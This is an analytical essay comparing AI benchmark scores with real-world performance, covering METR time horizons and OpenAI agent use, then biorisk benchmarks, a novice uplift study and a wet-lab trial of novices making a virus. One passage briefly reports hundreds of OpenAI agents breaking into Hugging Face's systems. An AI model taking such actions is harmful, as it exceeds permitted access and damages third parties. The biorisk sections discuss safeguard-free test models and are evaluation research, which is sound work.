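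Another experiment in the paper suggests that some of the apparent gap comes from the way evaluators time people. METR gave the same problems to its own staff, outside contractors and models. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff to fix them. The models did worse than the staff's times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. In one task, staff added simple comments to ten files in under five minutes. A contractor took an hour and a half, and the models failed in all 30 attempts. A model's measured time horizon on real work can therefore differ several-fold depending on whether the person being timed already knows the project.

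The newest models in the paper date from spring 2025. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This gives better estimates for strong models but doesn't in itself make the tasks messier. METR's study with maintainers is more relevant here, because it found that maintainers' acceptance rose somewhat more slowly than test results, which is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

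In August 2026, Epoch AI was still unsure how well training carries over to tasks that are hard to verify. It had found some transfer to unfamiliar problems: models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have used in training, and they rebuilt programs in rare programming languages nearly as well as in common ones. But when Epoch AI had models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, they improved little or not at all with practice. A new employee who started well but learned as little from each project would soon fall behind colleagues.

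### Fifteen minutes at OpenAI

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, made what has become a prominent argument that benchmarks have run far ahead of real work. His September 2026 essay, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, compares METR's horizons with a chart in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI had used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks its own researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and recorded how often the researchers had to step in.

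On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Naam read the 80% horizon from the chart as roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026, and about the same for July alone. Blockchain News reported that METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, which is about 12 times as long, or 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the agents' performance on OpenAI's research tasks would be 14 to 15 months behind the benchmark.

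Naam also gives ratios of 16 and 44, but neither uses a measured horizon. The ratio of 16 uses a four-hour horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which he extrapolated from its score on Epoch AI's capability index. The ratio of 44 uses the 11-hour horizon that the AI 2027 scenario had predicted for July.

A July result close to the average doesn't show that the real horizon stayed constant. If it had stayed constant for six months while the benchmark horizon doubled every four months, the ratio between them would have grown 2.8-fold, which would be strong evidence for a growing gap. But OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, and that its researchers' use of agents was increasing rapidly. When use grows quickly, most of the tasks in the average are recent ones. Suppose success rises by two points a month, from 70% in January to 82% in July,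 and the number of tasks doubles every month. The average over all the tasks is then 80%, only two points below the July rate, despite a 12-point improvement since January.

The researchers also gave agents more complex work as the year went on. A 15-minute task in July may have been messier than one in January, so the agents may have improved more than the chart shows.

The size of the gap is uncertain for other reasons. Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model, while OpenAI's figures cover its own agents over seven months. METR's agents work alone towards a fixed goal, but a researcher at OpenAI may interrupt an agent because of a new idea, and Naam's horizon counts only success without intervention. How the human task times were estimated could matter even more. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long a task would take a researcher who already knew the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference that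 METR found between its staff and contractors could account for the whole ratio. Naam acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, but he thinks the difference is much larger than this would explain. His figures are a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of task that researchers can safely hand over, but they are weak evidence of whether the gap is growing.

Some newer evidence suggests that benchmark progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. If performance on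 other work were still improving at its old pace, the gap would now be growing quickly.

The same investigation also gives a reason to think that AI has become more useful in practice. METR tentatively estimates that about 80% of the speedup comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, the models contribute a great deal to real, difficult work, mostly as assistants to human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

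Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR had to remove most of the evidence it considered most useful before publishing. The speedup is also hard to see in released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the case for a change of pace depends on including models Anthropic has kept internal. Studies of people using public models can't yet show whether real work has kept up with those scores.

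### Where real performance may be catching up

Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Any extra difficulty that real systems pose for hacking agents wasn't enough to stop them. Epoch AI thinks cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably a warning beforehand, so in this field high scores did go with real ability.

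This is better evidence that the gap is small in one field than that it is closing in general. To show that the gap has closed, we would need a comparable measurement from a year or two earlier. We also can't calculate a failure rate from a single incident. That rate matters more to an employer, who needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time, than to an attacker, who can fail many times and still do damage. Hacking also resembles a benchmark in that an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

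OpenAI's report is again the most detailed source on more ordinary work. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every one the staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. Fewer people were asking for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. These figures suggest that researchers found the agents worth using, but running time measures effort rather than results. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

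The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete freelance projects, allows a rough comparison of speed. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. If success falls as tasks get longer at the rate in METR's curve, with β at 0.88, the agents' time horizon grew nearly tenfold, doubling every two and a half months. That would be faster than METR's benchmark trend, so the gap would be closing. If success falls more steeply, with β at 1.5, the horizon doubled about every four months, and the gap would be constant. Some of the gain may come from new skills in design or video that have nothing to do with task length.

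### A measurement that could decide

Researchers could settle the question by measuring the same models' time horizons on real-world and benchmark-style tasks at several dates. They would need a random sample of tasks from ordinary jobs, timed on people who do those jobs, and a tidied version of each task that a program can score. Models would attempt both versions. The people who normally receive the work would judge the work on the original version without knowing whether a model or a person did it, and they would judge some human work too, as METR's maintainers did. The tasks would have to stay private so that developers couldn't train on them.

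The result would be a ratio for each model. If *T*ᵦ is the doubling time on the tidy versions and *T*ᵣ the doubling time on the real ones, in months, the ratio changes by

12 × (1/*T*ᵦ − 1/*T*ᵣ)

doublings a year. Zero means a constant gap, a positive number a growing one and a negative number a closing one. Starting from Naam's ratio of 12, the three cases in the table would lead after a year to about 25, 12 and 6.

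Current estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gap is closing, constant or growing. A horizon is typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If all the errors were independent, the change in the ratio from one year to another would be uncertain by a factor of about four, and it would take more than two years to detect a ratio that doubles annually. Using the same tasks for every model would reduce this uncertainty a lot. METR found that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction, which is why it trusts its trend more than any single estimate.

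The tidy tasks would also have to be long enough. METR's current set can't reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours. If the benchmark horizon stops rising there because the set lacks longer tasks, while the real horizon keeps growing, the ratio will fall whether or not models have become better at messy work.

A company with good records could run a cheaper version now. OpenAI, for example, could take a random sample of the tasks that its researchers gave to agents in January, restore the files to their original state, and have each later model attempt them without help. The results would show whether the real horizon grew between January and July, and rising use and harder assignments would not affect them.

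## What do biology benchmarks measure?

The gap between test scores and real-world performance matters in biology because developers use benchmarks partly to judge biorisk, the risk that AI helps someone cause serious harm with a biological agent. A model could add to that risk without being able to do a biologist's job if it helped people get past steps where they would otherwise fail. Some of those steps take place in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological material, but nearly all the tests are done on a computer.

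### The three most common tests

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined the biorisk evaluations of eight AI developers. The most common public benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), parts of LAB-Bench, and parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the VCT. Its questions describe a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. The developers wanted practical problems whose answers nobody could find on the internet, and many questions draw on tacit knowledge. The methods covered are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful applications, but the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

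Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. The experts' score looks very low for people answering questions about their own work, but the scoring is harsh. In the version that the experts took, each question comes with a list of statements, and the answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones and none of the others. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the rest. The expert's score would be

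0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

A model that judged each statement correctly 85% of the time would score 44%. Real statements aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how a modest advantage on each statement can double the score. The result is still impressive, but it doesn't mean that o3 knew twice as much virology as the virologists.

Rodriques (2024) announced *LAB-Bench* for FutureHouse, an organisation that wants to automate scientific research. The benchmark's 2,457 questions, in eight categories, cover biology research in general and test skills such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and planning laboratory procedures. Its designers didn't set out to measure dangerous abilities, and some of the tasks are artificial. For one part, they inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked the model to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble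 the ones people make in the lab. They also point out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Its designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" such knowledge, so the test didn't need to resemble laboratory work. Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz. They consider the VCT much more informative about biorisk than either of the other two benchmarks.

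A fourth test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), comes closer to the threat that worries developers, because biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons. But like the others, it consists of written questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. None of the four tests requires anyone to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or carry out a procedure.

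### Current scores and saturation

By mid-2025, LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated, and models clearly outscored human experts on most public biology tests, after mostly trailing them in early 2023. The VCT was the exception, though Anthropic described it as saturated in the system card for Claude 4 (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards) because the model had beaten the experts' average. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since even the best score, o3's, was far from perfect.

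VCT scores have since risen modestly. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model about 54% without the Codex scaffold. If the figures are comparable, the best listed score rose by about ten points after o3, and the VCT still wasn't saturated.

Developers' scores may not be fully comparable, because developers don't all use the same questions. Of the 279 questions in the full test, 172 require images. The Beam report covers only the other 107 and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. Image questions may be harder for some models, so a text-only score could differ from a full one.

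Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. In its report on a different unreleased model, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in the HPCT and a similar test of molecular biology. If a model refuses half of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right, its score is 30% when refusals count as wrong and 60% when they are left out. As with the safety filters in GDPx, the lower score is poor evidence of what the model could do without its safeguards. The higher score is better evidence, but it will be inaccurate if the model refuses mainly hard questions or mainly easy ones.

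SecureBio can avoid this problem when a developer gives it a "railfree" model, which has its safeguards switched off and isn't trained to refuse requests. SecureBio had a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What developers disclosed in 2025

Ho and Berg defined benchmarks narrowly, as closed questions that a program can grade. By that definition, four of the ten biorisk evaluations that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 were benchmarks, as were two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no published biorisk results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

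The evaluations that weren't benchmarks included expert attempts to draw out dangerous help and trials with human participants, so they could in principle have been more informative. But the developers disclosed too little for outsiders to tell what these evaluations measured. Ho and Berg's main example is Anthropic's text-based trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, which is apparently 125%.

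That could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the system card didn't give the range or the marking scheme. It also mentioned a "raw uplift" of 0.8 without defining it. Ho and Berg's best guess at the formula was

raw uplift = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

where *a* is the score with the model and *b* the score without it. A raw uplift of 0.8 then means that *a* is five times *b*, which is the same threshold in another form and leaves the puzzle where it was. Anthropic had still disclosed more than its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear thresholds for individual tests at all.

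Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed marking scheme for such a trial could help an attacker. The maximum score, or a statement of how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, seems harder to misuse. Developers also have a reason to test lightly or report little, since a worrying result means extra safeguards and delays.

Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations made it plausible that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but were not strong evidence of it. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely right to release Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. Anthropic called this step precautionary because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk.

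Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt the risk. The first is that making a weapon takes manual skill that people learn by practice. The second is that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Developers' tests barely touched on either. Ho and Berg weren't sure how much weight the objections deserve, since experts discussing synthetic viruses don't treat manual skill as the main obstacle, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

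### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, from November 2026, describes several evaluations of a kind that the 2025 cards didn't have. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's descriptions of them at length. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. The correct answers come from 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorized them. With so few results, though, chance could have a large effect on the score. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty.

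Another evaluation, by Sequitur Research, is closer to laboratory work. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design a way to check the results. This would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model designed the experiment, operated the instruments, handled samples and recovered from mistakes without human guidance after the run started.

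The simulation assumed an advanced facility with plenty of resources, so a good result would be better evidence of what a well-funded group could automate than of what a novice could do. OpenAI also says it has no threshold yet for concerning uplift on this test. Without one, readers can't tell what result would have changed the company's decision.

OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without safety guardrails would come up with new biological threats from minimal, open-ended prompts. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. This is a fair reason, but without the findings, outsiders have to trust the two experts' judgment of the one model they tested.

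Outside testing has improved matters more than the system cards have. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol before release and put a full technical report on its website, with all the benchmark scores and a description of its methods. Ho and Berg had suggested giving more weight to such third parties, because they don't have the developers' incentive to find nothing.

### From exam questions to raw data

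Newer benchmarks are meant to be closer to biologists' daily work. One is *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 tasks that experts wrote for OpenAI. In the paper, Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that the vast majority of biology benchmarks test knowledge with narrow questions, while research is often ambiguous.

On November 6, 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, which consists of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data but doesn't have to produce any. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. These usually come from experiments that worked. A student at the bench may first get four blurry images and one that contradicts the others, and has to decide whether the hypothesis is wrong or somebody mixed up the samples. OpenAI reports improvements from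 GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but says that models still fall short on this kind of work.

Anthropic's BioMysteryBench also uses real, noisy data, and it gives a better idea of how reliable the answers are. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, it has 99 questions, such as which organ a set of cells came from or which gene a researcher had switched off. At least one of up to five experts solved 76, and none solved the other 23. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on the questions experts solved and 29.6% on the rest.

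The model tried every question five times. On the questions that experts could solve, it was nearly always right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. On the 23 that no expert had solved, it typically succeeded only once or twice. That is still remarkable, but a scientist with five different answers and no answer key wouldn't know which one to believe. Some of the 23 may be impossible, in which case the score understates how well the model can do on the others.

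Models seem to do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. (This benchmark, from the company Gamow Labs, is unrelated to LAB-Bench.) The agent sees the records that existed when the laboratory had to choose its next experiment, and commits to a plan. Its score is the share of criteria the plan meets, out of 20 to 22 based on what the laboratory actually decided.

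GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the margins of error are about seven or eight points either way. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. This resembles the poor judgement of the research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. But the designers reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which partly explains the low scores. An agent could also lose points for proposing a sensible experiment that the laboratory hadn't chosen.

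### Novices with and without a model

All these scores are for models working alone. To measure uplift, researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio had novices attempt the same kind of questions with and without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, with "in silico" meaning on a computer.

The study used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, the HPCT and LAB-Bench, and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a background in science or engineering answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with models and working with only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the long design and coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned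 each of them to one condition, usually for a single task.

Participants with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The others had to use a version of Google search without AI summaries. The study platform logged all use of its models, though some people could have used a chatbot elsewhere.

According to the paper's abstract, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The body of the paper shows that this figure is an odds ratio:

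odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₁ is the chance of a correct answer with a model and *p*₀ is the chance without one. If *p*₀ is 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives a *p*₁ of about 18%, which is 3.6 times as high. The paper reports a rise from approximately 5% to over 17%. That is a large improvement, but the novices with models still got most answers wrong.

The effect varied a great deal from one set of tasks to another:

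| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-Form Virology, a design problem, was the only one of the eight on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave all participants the paper the problem was based on, so the novices didn't have to find the key source, which is where a model might have helped most. The models didn't automatically receive the paper, and sometimes refused to answer. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. So the result doesn't show that models are useless for long virology problems, but it suggests that some of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information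 quickly.

On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with models did better than experts without them. The novices scored 27.7% on the VCT and 41.3% on the HPCT, compared with 22.2% and 31.0% for the experts. The experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues. The study didn't test experts with the same models, so it can't show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts or helps both equally.

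The novices would often have done better by copying the model's answer. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who used models. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and they may have rejected correct answers as a result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of general questions, novices with models did better than the best model alone, scoring 27.8% to its 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted online, so working with the models may not explain the higher score.

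The results look much better than those of the Oxford trial on medical advice, where people with models did no better than people without them. One likely reason is that these novices worked from a complete written question, while the patients in the Oxford trial had to decide which symptoms to mention. Someone trying to make an experiment work would be more like the patients, because nobody would have picked out the relevant facts for them.

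Novices were also poor judges of whether their answers were right. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without. A confident mistake loses only one question on a test, but could waste weeks of work and the materials in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the models' safeguards did little to stop participants. The abstract says that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, while the results section says that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. The second statement is weaker because some people may have had trouble and not written about it, but it still suggests that refusals were not a major obstacle on these tasks.

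Ten people produced all the results on the written questions, so another ten might have done noticeably better or worse. The larger limitation is that every task ended with an answer on a screen. The study is good evidence that 2025 models helped novices solve written and coding problems in biology, but Zhang and colleagues call the models' effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial, found no significant difference in the share of novices who completed the whole set of tasks (5.2% with models and 6.6% with only the internet).

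## What did the laboratory trial of novices find?

Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) call it the largest and longest trial of whether language models help novices with complex work in a physical laboratory. The few earlier laboratory studies were pilots with ten people or fewer, covered only short tasks, or both.

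### Eight weeks without a teacher

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they did not represent the general public. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

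The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. At the start these included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. All participants took a four-hour course in using such models before the researchers assigned them to a group. Firewalls kept the internet group away from chatbots and AI search summaries. Four of its members later reported occasional use of AI, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Both groups could read online forums but couldn't post questions or message anyone for help.

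The trial had five tasks: measuring very small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring RNA. Together they model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials, including a virus that doesn't cause disease, and kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out the whole process. For each task, participants got a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

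The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. The table combines the paper's results with numbers of people calculated from the rounded percentages in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
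|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

### What nine successes can rule out

On the main measure, completing the core tasks, four people succeeded in the model group and five in the other group. The significance test gave a P value of 0.759. If the models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to be in either group. The chance of finding four or more of them in the model group would then be about the same as the chance of getting four or more heads in nine coin tosses, which is roughly three in four. This result is therefore quite normal for models that don't help, but it would also be unsurprising if the models helped a little and their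 group was slightly unlucky.

The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

We can be more confident about the absolute success rate. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true rate for such novices with mid-2025 models was probably between about 2% and 13%. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the trial rules out anything like 40% under these conditions.

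The low success rates also made the trial much less sensitive than the researchers had intended. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 8.57 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with models. The constant 8.57 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. For the planned rates, *n* is 72, close to the 75 that the researchers aimed for. But to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 350 people in each group. With the groups they had, and five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 successes to reach significance. Ten successes, twice as many as in the internet group, would still have counted as no significant difference.

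The same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. In the internet group, 14 people completed the cloning task and nine produced the virus. If these successes were unrelated, we would expect one or two people to have done both, but at least five did. Some participants were evidently much better at this work than others, or worked harder at it. Assigning a handful of such people to one group rather than the other could hide a modest effect of the models.

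### Signs of help along the way

The clearest sign that the models helped comes from cell culture, where the model group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher, slightly short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Participants in that group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rate was 17 points and statistically significant (P = 0.025).

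That second comparison is less reliable than it looks. It excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the two groups may no longer be alike. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result in four independent tests about 19% of the time.

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided every task except the first into steps, 22 in total, and counted how many people in each group completed each step. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. However, the steps within a task aren't independent evidence, because anyone who completes the fifth has also completed the first four. If five more people start a task because of a chatbot, their group can stay ahead at every later step even if the chatbot doesn't help them again. In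 an analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that the models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are, given the data. The model allows for differences in skill between participants and uses evidence from each task to inform the estimates for the others, so a clear benefit in cell culture makes some benefit in virus production more plausible. The researchers estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the three core tasks together (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35).

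A 1.42-fold increase would raise a 12% success rate to 17%. Under the Bayesian model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86% for a typical task and 78% for the core sequence. These figures suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial had produced so few successes. It also assumes that the tasks are similar enough to pool, and the results for cell culture and cloning went in opposite directions. The upper end of the interval is more informative because it makes an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely, whereas novices in the study of written biology tasks had improved more than threefold.

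Participants noticed that the models weren't helping as much as they had hoped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the model group became less convinced that the models were useful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean. METR's software developers, by contrast, still believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Their feedback was less clear than that of the novices, who could tell whether their cells were alive or dead.

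Heavier use of the models also didn't lead to more success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. The average participant in the model group sent 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, which is one of the easier ways to show a model what has gone wrong. Some participants might have got more out of the same models if they had been better trained to use them. Hong and colleagues can't say how much of the disappointing result came from the models and how much from the way people used them.

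### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With models |
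|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The group that knew the work best made the least accurate predictions, but there were too few forecasters for the differences between groups to be statistically significant.

The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much the models would add. The virologists' main mistake was the first. Their median forecasts imply that the models would multiply success by about 1.3, which matches the Bayesian estimate for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The trial measured this ratio too poorly to show that the virologists were right. But their answers suggest that part of what surprised the experts was how hard beginners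 find laboratory work, perhaps because people with long experience of a procedure forget how long it took them to learn it.

The survey also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak (accidental or deliberate) in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The forecasters who proved most accurate about the trial gave a lower median of 0.18%.

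Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's predictions by then, so we can't attribute all the change to the trial. But a small change seems reasonable, because the trial tested only one of the things that would have to go right for an attacker, and used models that would be years out of date by 2028.

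The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak's probability rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. This fivefold difference roughly doubled their estimate, presumably because they thought other obstacles would remain.

The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the model group was 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 7%, the formula above implies that a trial would need around 870 people in each group to detect the difference in 2030. So even if the forecasters are right, a repeat of the same size would probably find no significant difference again.

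### Where the cloning attempts went wrong

The trial's original analysis seemed to show that novices struggled mainly with the hands-on lab work. In the cloning task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. They then had to assemble the DNA by hand. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the researchers recorded that 56 of those had requested the right pieces, but only 12 people completed the task.

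In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, presented a different explanation. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND had gone back to the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They discovered that many people recorded as choosing correctly had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Classifying people by their last attempt gives the following breakdown:

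| What happened to the 77 people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Just over half of those who requested materials were therefore following a plan that couldn't work, regardless of their manual skill. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. On the original count, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%.

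People who chose the right plan may also have been more careful or more skilled at lab work, so the others would probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time even if they had been given that plan. As an optimistic estimate, if all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, compared with 14 in the internet group.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which fits what the trial's own researchers had seen. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than people without, but the materials they requested were correct about as often. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The number of failed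 plans doesn't measure the models' error rate, though, because a participant can also ask a poor question or misunderstand a good answer. The mid-2025 models performed badly on poorly written prompts, which beginners are likely to write.

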